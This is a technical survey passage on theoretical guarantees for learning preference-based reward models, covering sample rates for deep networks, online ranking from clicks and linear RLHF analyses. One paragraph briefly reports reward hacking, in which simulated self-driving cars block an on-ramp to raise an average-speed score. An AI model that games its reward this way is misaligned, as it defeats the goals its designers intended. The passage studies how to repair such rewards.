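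The greedy algorithms must also sample exactly from the policy proportional to $\pi_0(x)e^{\eta\hat f(x)}$. With five candidate answers, this takes five evaluations of the score. For free-form text, the normalising constant is a sum over every answer the language model could write, so developers approximate the policy by further training. The proofs rely on the exact form to keep every answer's probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy. An approximately trained policy can violate this bound and stop producing some answers.

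## Deep reward models trained on a fixed dataset

A learner that receives all its comparisons in advance doesn't have to explore; it only has to fit a score to them. For this easier problem, theorists have proved guarantees for deep networks without treating the network as linear or assuming that some network computes the true score.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, work with a dataset of $N$ comparisons. Each one consists of a question $s$, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, two answers from a list of $K$, and a vote. The same $K$ answers are available for every question, and $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe the input. The learner fits a ReLU network $\hat f$ by maximum likelihood. From then on it gives each question the answer $\hat a(s)$ with the highest fitted score. If $a^*(s)$ is the best answer, the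 regret of this decision rule is

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E_s\big[f(s,a^*(s))-f(s,\hat a(s))\big].$$

This is an average loss per question, not a total over rounds, so a bound on it is informative if it goes to zero as $N$ grows.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Luo and colleagues replace realizability with the assumption that the true score is smooth. Roughly, a score has Hölder smoothness $\beta$ if its first $\beta$ derivatives exist and are bounded. A finite network usually can't match such a score exactly, so the error has two parts. *Approximation error* is the gap between the true score and the best network in the class, and more data doesn't reduce it. *Estimation error* arises because the network that best fits the $N$ observed votes may not be the best one for new votes. A larger network lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error.

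A rough count shows where the two balance. Describing a function of smoothness $\beta$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ numbers. Estimating that many numbers from $N$ votes leaves a squared error of about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}/N$. Setting this equal to the squared approximation error $\varepsilon^2$ gives

$$\varepsilon^2=N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

This is the classical rate for estimating smooth functions, and no method can beat it in the worst case. With $\beta=2$ and $d=10$ the exponent is 2/7, so halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data, and halving the error itself takes 128 times as much.

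Luo and colleagues prove a squared error of order $N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithms. This exponent is half the classical one, so when $d = 5\beta$, halving the squared error takes 128 times as much data instead of about 11. The exponent is smaller because the proof bounds the estimation error by the square root of the ratio of complexity to $N$, and the approximation error by $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. The expected log-likelihood is flat around the true score, so a score that is off by $\varepsilon$ lowers it only by order $\varepsilon^2$. A finer proof could use this to tighten both bounds.

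Sun and colleagues had already come closer to the classical rate. They train a network on a fixed embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that a language model computes for a question and answer together. Their bound limits how far the predicted winning chances are from the true ones, and it falls with exponent

$$\frac{(1+\rho)\beta}{(1+\rho)\beta+d}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and describes how rare very lopsided comparisons are. The chance of drawing a comparison in which the weaker option's winning probability is at most $t$ must be at most $Ct^\rho$. Setting $\rho=1$ gives the classical exponent. This is always allowed if $C$ is large enough, because the paper's smoothness assumption also bounds the scores. If scores can differ by 10, $C$ has to be about 22,000.

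Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, also reach the classical rate, for a model in which each of $n$ competitors has a fixed strength and a network adds the effect of circumstances. Up to logarithms, the error of the network part, before squaring, is of order

$$N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\sqrt{n/N}.$$

The second term comes from estimating the $n$ strengths. On 21,385 professional tennis matches between 389 players, with 66 features, the model predicted 64.6% of the later matches correctly. A version with linear effects got 63.4%, and strengths alone got 60.7%. For $\beta=2$ the first term of the bound is still about 0.75 with this much data, so the theorem doesn't explain the network's success. Individual strengths also help little with a language model's answers, because most answers appear in only one comparison. With 40,000 comparisons between 80,000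 different answers, the second term is 1.4.

The theorems in both papers by Luo and colleagues assume that training finds the best-fitting network, but *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* notes that gradient methods typically find only local optima. As with the greedy online methods, the error bound grows if training falls short of the best fit. For two answers whose scores differ by at most 2, a log-likelihood that is 0.001 per vote below the best fit adds about 0.01 to the bound on the squared error.

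### Thousands of dimensions

The classical rate deteriorates quickly as the number of inputs grows. The table is for $\beta=2$.

| Dimensions $d$ | Exponent for squared error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 2/7 | 11 times |
| 66 | 2/35 | 185,000 times |
| 4,096 | 1/1,025 | over $10^{308}$ times |

A language model's embedding can have 4,096 entries. If the score is smooth in all of them but has no other structure, the theory gives essentially no guarantee of learning.

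Even with 10 dimensions, the constants in the first theorem of Luo and colleagues are far from practical. For $\beta=2$ and 100,000 comparisons, the theorem's network has about a million units per layer and 104,000 layers. The error bound contains the factor $81d^3(\log N)^2$ and falls below 1 only after about $10^{65}$ comparisons, leaving out constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Their experiments, with 10 features and 16,384 training comparisons, used networks with 3 to 13 layers of 4 to 4,096 units. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, as the trade-off predicts, but a broad range of sizes did nearly equally well.

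The usual solution is to assume that the problem has fewer dimensions than the embedding. The embeddings of real answers might lie near a 10-dimensional surface, in which case the second row of the table would apply. Or the score might depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, as $\cos(3a^\top x)$ depends on one. Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that deep ReLU networks can exploit such structure in ordinary regression. Sun and colleagues build on his work, but their theorem and that of Luo and colleagues still depend on the full $d$. Even if the answers in the dataset lie near such a surface, a language model trained to maximise the fitted score may produce answers away from it, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

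### How clear preferences speed up the rate

The decision rule only needs to rank the best answer first, so errors in the score don't always matter. Suppose the best answer leads every other answer by at least $\Delta$ on every question. If the learner picks an answer that is worse by $\delta$, its estimates for the two answers must be off by at least $\delta$ in total. Call this total error $e$. Since $e\ge\delta\ge\Delta$, the loss satisfies

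$$\delta\le\frac{e^2}{\delta}\le\frac{e^2}{\Delta}.$$

The regret is therefore proportional to the squared error. Without the lead, we only know that $\delta\le e$. If $e$ is typically 0.01 and $\Delta$ is 0.4, the bound on the regret is 0.00025 with the lead and 0.01 without it.

Luo and colleagues use a weaker *margin condition* that allows some close questions. For every other answer $a'$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, it requires

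$$P_s\Big(P(a^*\text{ beats }a')-\tfrac12\le t\Big)\le c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=1/2$, the share of questions on which the best answer leads by at most $t$ is proportional to $t$. For example, if the best answer's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it is below 60% on a fifth of the questions. Values of $\alpha$ near 0 hardly restrict anything, and values near 1 rule out nearly all close questions. This condition concerns only the true score, whereas Kang's margin condition had to hold for every network in the class.

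Under this condition, Luo and colleagues bound the regret by the squared error to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. We can improve this to $1/(2-\alpha)$ by sorting questions by how much the learner loses on them. Losses of at most $\eta$ occur only on close questions, so they add at most order $\eta\cdot\eta^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Larger losses add at most the average of $e^2/\eta$, and choosing the best $\eta$ gives the new power. (The published proof instead sorts questions by the lead of the best answer over the runner-up, and treats any mistake on a close question as cheap. With three or more answers this can fail, since the learner may pick the worst one.)

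The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve the regret bound with $\beta=2$ and $d=10$.

| Margin $\alpha$ | Published bound | Classical error rate and improved power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 million times | 128 times |
| 1/2 | 16,384 times | 38 times |
| Close to 1 | 128 times | 11 times |

The last row is rarely attainable for a smooth score. If A is best for some questions and B for others, and questions vary continuously, the two tie on some questions in between. If the score's slopes are bounded, the share of questions near such a tie is at least proportional to $t$, so $\alpha$ can't exceed 1/2. The exceptions are problems in which few questions fall near the ties or one answer is always best.

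Very clear preferences can also make the bound worse, because the squared error includes a factor of $1/\kappa$. If the scores of two answers always differ by $\Delta$, the regret bound is proportional to $1/(\kappa\Delta)$, which is 4.8 for $\Delta=2$ but 2,200 for $\Delta=10$. A larger gap makes it easier to pick the better answer, but the proof relies on learning the scores accurately, which is hard when votes are lopsided. Based on their theorem, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are relatively close in score.

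In experiments, reward models mostly did better when trained on clear comparisons. Sun and colleagues used a reward model in place of human annotators and sampled ten answers per question. When they trained on the two middle-ranked answers, the fitted score often failed to improve the language model's output. Comparing answers to different questions, which usually differ more in score, largely solved the problem. Luo and colleagues replaced the winning chances in 10% to 80% of their comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%, and regret rose with the share replaced. The true scores were the same across these runs, so the result shows that noisy votes increase regret but doesn't test the effect of $\alpha$.

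How developers collect data can also affect the margins. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), building comparisons from the best of several sampled answers widens the margin between every pair, and sampling more answers widens it further. These are margins in the score induced by the selected data, and that score itself changes with the number of samples.

### From average error to online learning

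The proof by Luo and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent votes. An online learner chooses each pair in response to earlier votes, so the votes aren't independent. This step can probably be repaired, since the proof for linear scores uses noise bounds that allow such choices.

The next step, from well-predicted votes to accurate scores, is harder to transfer. The proof requires every answer to be well connected to the others through comparisons. Comparing all pairs equally often is ideal. If ten answers form a chain and the dataset compares each only with its neighbours, the error bound is 20 times larger. If one answer appears in a single comparison, the bound is multiplied by a factor that grows in proportion to $N$, so the bound never reaches zero. A good online learner creates this situation because it is designed to stop showing answers that look bad. The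 proof also assumes that the dataset compares each pair equally often on every question, while an online learner picks its pairs to suit the question.

Even with good coverage, the theorem bounds only the average squared error over questions from the fixed distribution. An optimistic learner needs a *uniform* bound, one that covers every pair it might show. In the example of the hidden cap on the 50-dimensional sphere, a model that scores every point zero has a mean squared error of at most $1.3\times10^{-19}$ on random points, yet it misses every good option. A smooth error can also be small on average but large at some points. In a 10-dimensional unit cube, an error that rises with slope 1 to a peak of 0.4 can have a mean square below one in a million.

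*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* leaves the problem of a uniform bound open. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also states that its confidence bound for linear scores doesn't automatically apply to a network whose layers are trained jointly. The paper's later steps would work for such a network only with a uniform error bound.

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good choice when the learner picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate answers and the fitted scores are all correct, except that one worthless answer gets a score of 1 instead of 0. If the best answer is worth 0.9, the mean squared error over the candidates is only 0.001, but the learner picks the worthless answer and loses 0.9. Luo and colleagues guard against this by summing the squared errors over all $K$ answers instead of averaging them, which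 adds a factor of at least $\sqrt K(K-1)/2$ to their bound, or about 16,000 for 1,000 answers. Online votes would soon correct the overestimate, but another could take its place, and the offline theorem doesn't limit how many times this could happen. Underestimates are more dangerous because a greedy learner may never show the underestimated answer and so never collect the votes that would correct its score.

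A learner can still use the offline theorem by showing random pairs for $N$ rounds, fitting the network once, and then always showing the answer with the highest fitted score. If questions are drawn independently and the list of answers is short and fixed, its total regret is at most of order $N+T\mathcal E$. For $\beta=2$ and $d=10$, with no margin condition and the classical error rate, the best choice of $N$ gives regret of order $T^{7/8}$, so halving the average regret takes 256 times as many rounds. The published exponents give regret of order $T^{21/22}$, so halving the average takes about 4 million times as many. Both bounds are sublinear and hold for a network that learns its features, but they assume an exact fit and a list of answers short enough for random pairs to cover.

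## Neural systems analysed through linear scores

Theorems for fixed datasets cover networks that learn their own features, but they give slow rates once the learner has to explore. Many papers on online systems simplify the analysis by proving the regret bound for a score that is linear in fixed features, although they train a network in their experiments. Some then extend the proof to very wide networks, while others do not extend it to neural networks.

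### Ranking search results from clicks

In online learning to rank, a user types a query, the learner ranks the candidate documents, and the user clicks on some of them. *PairRank* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives each document a linear score. It fits the weights by logistic regression on pairs in which the user clicked one document and passed over the other. To keep the noise in different pairs independent, it uses only pairs that don't overlap, such as positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4.

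Such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model well. Suppose a user clicks on two documents independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If there is exactly one click, the chance that it went to the first document is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}=\sigma\Big(\ln\frac p{1-p}-\ln\frac q{1-q}\Big),$$

so a document's score is the log-odds of a click. The fit is worse if users stop reading after a click, because the method counts the next document as seen and rejected. One type of simulated user in the experiments clicks on a highly relevant document 90% of the time and then stops half of the time. For this user, the upper of two equally relevant documents wins about 85% of the pairs with one click. The theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero, which holds here only if each document is on top equally often.

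PairRank computes a confidence interval for the probability that one document beats another, and treats the pair's order as certain if the interval excludes 50%. It groups documents linked by uncertain pairs into blocks, orders the blocks using the certain pairs, and shuffles the documents within each block. Suppose the correct order of five documents is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and PairRank is unsure only about the pairs (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 5). It then places a block containing documents 1 and 2 above a block containing documents 3, 4 and 5.

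Regret is the total number of misordered pairs over all rounds. The list 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 has three, and random shuffling within the two blocks produces two on average. This measure does not depend on the scores, so swapping two nearly equal documents adds as much regret as swapping a good one with a useless one.

Jia and colleagues state a regret of order $d\log^4T$. Regret can grow logarithmically because a pair of documents stops adding regret once its error bar is narrow compared with its *gap*, the distance between its true winning chance and 50%. The bound therefore depends on $\Delta$, the smallest gap between any two documents for the same query. The theorem's formula squares a term proportional to $d/\Delta^2$, so the rate should be $d^2\log^4T/\Delta^4$.

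That factor can be enormous. One of the two test datasets has 125 documents per query on average. If scores lie between 0 and 1, two of 125 documents must have scores within 0.0081 of each other, so $\Delta$ is at most 0.002 and $1/\Delta^4$ is at least 60 billion. New queries can only lower $\Delta$, and if it keeps falling as $T$ grows, the bound is no longer logarithmic.

### From a linear ranker to a neural one

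Jia and Wang (2022), in *Learning Neural Ranking Models Online from Implicit User Feedback*, replace the linear score with a ReLU network and use the wide-network theory behind NeuralUCB. Their algorithm, olRankNet, has a stated regret of $\tilde d\log^2T$, again with a factor that depends on the smallest gap. If the gap stays fixed, this bound is sublinear even when $\tilde d$ grows at the known rate for the ReLU kernel's information gain, $T^{(d-1)/d}$, whereas the bound for neural dueling bandits is not. But the smaller of the two feature sets has $d=136$ features, so halving the bound on average regret would take about $2^{136}$ times as many rounds.

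The theorem requires a network width $m$ of order $T^7$, or about $10^{26}$ for the 5,000 rounds in the experiments. Even this is too narrow by the paper's own formula. Ignoring depth and the penalty, the error from treating the network as linear contains the term $T^{13/6}m^{-1/6}$, which is of order $T$ at a width of $T^7$. The proof works only if the error is smaller than the gap, which requires a width of at least order $T^{13}$.

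The experiments used 100 units per layer and kept only the diagonal of the gradient matrix, so the error bars differed from those in the theorem. With simulated clicks on real documents, the neural ranker performed worse than PairRank at first but later overtook it.

A second paper by Jia and Wang, *Scalable Exploration for Neural Online Learning to Rank with Perturbed Feedback* (2022), does not use the matrix. It trains several rankers on the same clicks, adding different random noise to each ranker's labels. If all the rankers agree on the order of two documents, the learner treats that order as certain. The system, P²NeurRank, uses neural networks, but the regret theorem in the main text is for a linear ranker and gives a rate of $d\log^2T$. Jia and Wang write that the linear analysis "can be readily applied to the neural ranker".

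A linear score simplifies the proof. The logistic loss can be written as $\ln(1+e^u)-yu$, which is convex in the score difference $u$ even when noise pushes the label $y$ outside the range from 0 to 1. With a penalty on the weights, each ranker therefore still has a single best fit. The noise also shifts each pair's estimate by a roughly normally distributed amount, with a spread proportional to the pair's relative width, so disagreement between the rankers can replace the error bar.

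The theorem requires far more noise and more rankers than the experiments used. If the noise is on the scale of the error bars, the formula in the proof requires about 160 rankers for a failure probability of 1 in 5,000, while two worked best in the experiments. With 136 features, the same formula requires adding noise with a standard deviation of at least 272 to labels of 0 and 1, while the experiments used noise with a variance of 0.1 or less. Since the regret bound is proportional to the noise variance, the rate the theorem supports is at least $d^3\log^2T$.

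An appendix adapts the algorithm to the neural case by adding noise to the penalty on each weight as well as to the labels. It bounds the chance that the learner is uncertain about a pair, but doesn't state a regret theorem for networks. The required width is again $T^7$.

The neural bound also has a problem with its waiting period. In the linear proof, the learner waits until varied documents have shrunk every error bar below the gap. The length of this wait depends on the number of features and the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The neural lemma uses the same waiting period, although its error bars depend on the gradients with respect to all the weights. As with Neural-ADB, some directions remain untested, so the linear argument doesn't show that the error bars ever become small enough.

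The experiments support the use of noisy copies. With 100 units per layer, P²NeurRank did better than the diagonal-matrix version of olRankNet. With 16 units per layer, the full matrix is small enough to use. At that size, olRankNet did better with the full matrix than with the diagonal one, and P²NeurRank did about as well as the full-matrix version.

### Linear theorems for RLHF

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces VPO, which adds to the likelihood a bonus that favours score functions under which some policy would do very well. Like XPO, it gets optimism without error bars. The theorem assumes a score $\theta^\top\phi(x)$ with a fixed feature map $\phi$, and gives online regret of order $\sqrt T$. The experiments train language models, whose features change during training, so they do not meet this assumption.

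Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a network to correct a score written by hand. Such scores can have unintended effects. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a score based on average speed led self-driving cars to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge. The method collects comparisons between the behaviour that the corrected score produces and that of a reference policy.

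The theorem assumes that the total score of an attempt $\tau$ is $w^\top\phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known feature vector for the whole attempt. The algorithm compares the current policy with the reference policy if both could still be the best and their relative width is within a factor $C_1$ of the largest available. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair of policies. If the effects of actions on the environment are known, the regret is of order $C_1d\sqrt T/\kappa$, which is $C_1$ times the rate of an earlier linear method.

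In the experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switch off the check on relative width, because finding the most uncertain pair of policies is intractable for complex nonlinear scores. They say that the regret bounds don't cover this version. A second theorem, which doesn't need a linear score, shows that once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that the policy will stop changing. The theorem also assumes noiseless preferences based on how far each attempt falls short of optimal behaviour, while the simulated votes were noisy and based on total scores.

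The method matched or beat every baseline in four simulated tasks, with three random seeds each. The regret bound would be of little use for some of these tasks, even with linear scores. For example, controlling a diabetic patient's insulin takes 5,760 steps. If two attempts differ in score by 0.01 at every step, their undiscounted totals differ by 57.6, which makes $1/\kappa$ about $10^{25}$.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how well a policy trained on $n$ questions does on new ones. They assume that the score is linear in fixed features and that the learner sees true scores instead of votes. If training reaches a stationary point, the policy's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. Stochastic gradient ascent adds a term of order $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ training steps,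 so halving this term takes 256 times as many steps.

One of their theorems says that, with enough questions, the true weights are the only stationary point in a bounded region. The features must vary in every direction, and if they have length at most 1, the variance in the weakest direction can't exceed $1/d$. If the true weights also have length at most 1, the theorem needs at least

$$128\,d^3\ln(1296\,d^2)$$

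questions, which is about 170,000 for 5 features and $2\times10^{14}$ for 4,096. For smaller datasets, Li and colleagues assume among other things that the features of all possible answers to a question are linearly independent. This is possible only if there are at most $d$ answers, which rules out free-form text.

*Generalised bilinear* models relax the assumption that every answer has a score of its own. The chance that $x$ beats $x'$ becomes

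$$\sigma\big(\phi(x)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x')\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$. This allows cycles. With two features, three answers spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle can each beat the next about 70% of the time. The expression inside the sigmoid is still linear in the entries of $\Theta$, so the learner can use logistic regression on products of features. But 4,096 features give 8.4 million free entries, and $\phi$ still has to be known in advance.

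### Why a linear stand-in is attractive

The last layer of a reward model is linear, so the linear proof applies unchanged if a developer freezes the hidden layers and the true score is linear in the embedding.

The regret bounds can also fall below $T$ after a reasonable number of rounds. With 4,096 features, the bound of $d\sqrt T$ does so only after 17 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A staged algorithm that chooses among five candidates has a bound of $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, which falls below $T$ after about 6,600 rounds. Including the factor $1/\kappa=9.5$ raises this to about 600,000, still far fewer rounds than if $d$ were the network's total number of weights.

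Analysing a linear score also separates the difficulty of exploration from the difficulty of learning features. The upper and lower regret bounds for linear scores nearly match, so they show how much regret comes from exploration when the features are perfect. If an algorithm's regret grows linearly even with perfect features, a better network won't fix the problem.

### When the features are slightly wrong

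The proof requires features that stay fixed during training, as do the proofs for methods that explore only through the last layer. But freezing the features also keeps any errors in them. If answers A and B have the same features but their true scores differ by at least 0.4, every linear score is off by at least 0.2 on one of them.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, study scores that are linear except for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on each option. For numerical rewards, their regret bound has an extra term of order

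$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T,$$

up to a logarithm. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 4,096 features, this allows a loss of $0.05\times64=3.2$ per round. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is useless. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the error would have to be below 0.0016.

The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because the learner estimates each score as a weighted sum of past rewards. Random noise in the rewards averages out as data accumulate, but the feature errors can all shift the estimate in the same direction. Their combined effect is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and even a well-chosen set of test options only guarantees that this sum is at most $\sqrt d$.

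An example shows that this difficulty is real and not just the result of a loose proof. In 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 unit vectors can have pairwise inner products that all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose these vectors are the embeddings of 10,000 answers, and one answer scores 0.5 while the rest score 0. If $\theta$ is 0.5 times the good answer's embedding, the linear score is exactly right for the good answer and off by at most 0.05 for the others. But any of the 10,000 answers could be the good one, and a vote between two of the others is equally likely to go either way. On average, the learner must show about half of the answers before it shows the good one.

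The difficulty is much smaller with few candidates, because SquareCB's bound for approximate realizability grows with the number of candidates instead of the number of features. With five candidates and the same error of 0.05, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.56 per round.

A developer could also retrain the hidden layers periodically and start a new linear bandit after each update. With $M$ phases of equal length, the exploration terms sum to $d\sqrt{MT}$, so ten phases multiply the usual bound by about 3.2. This is worthwhile if retraining makes the features more accurate. But the linear theorem takes the feature error $\varepsilon$ as given, so proving that retraining reduces it would require a theory of how networks learn features.

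*ActiveDPO* (2025) studies how to choose which comparisons to ask people for. It objects to the linear assumption for a different reason, arguing that linear methods select data without regard to the language model that the data will train. ActiveDPO uses the language model itself as the score function, through the implied score in DPO, and measures uncertainty with that score's gradients, so the selection can change as the model learns. But proving that these gradients give valid error bars again requires the model to stay close to its linear approximation, as in neural dueling bandits.

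### What carries over to a network

Lower bounds for linear scores also apply to neural scores. Two hidden ReLU units can represent any linear score, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$. A class of networks with suitably bounded weights therefore includes the linear scores, so a learner's worst-case regret over the class is at least as large as its worst-case regret on the linear problems.

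Results about the votes, such as how little information lopsided comparisons provide, also carry over because they depend on the sigmoid, not on how the learner computes the scores. The selection rules can carry over too if the confidence widths are valid.

The upper bounds for linear scores don't carry over to networks that change their features, because they rely on confidence widths that are valid and shrink at a known rate. For a linear score, the confidence ellipsoid provides valid widths, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds how fast they shrink. Neither guarantee covers a network whose features change, so a $\sqrt T$ regret theorem for linear scores doesn't imply $\sqrt T$ regret for the network in the same paper's experiments.

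If the network is frozen, the linear theorem applies again only if the developer can also bound the feature error $\varepsilon$, which is the largest error on any answer the learner might show. Held-out comparisons can estimate how well a linear score predicts votes on average, but that average does not bound $\varepsilon$.
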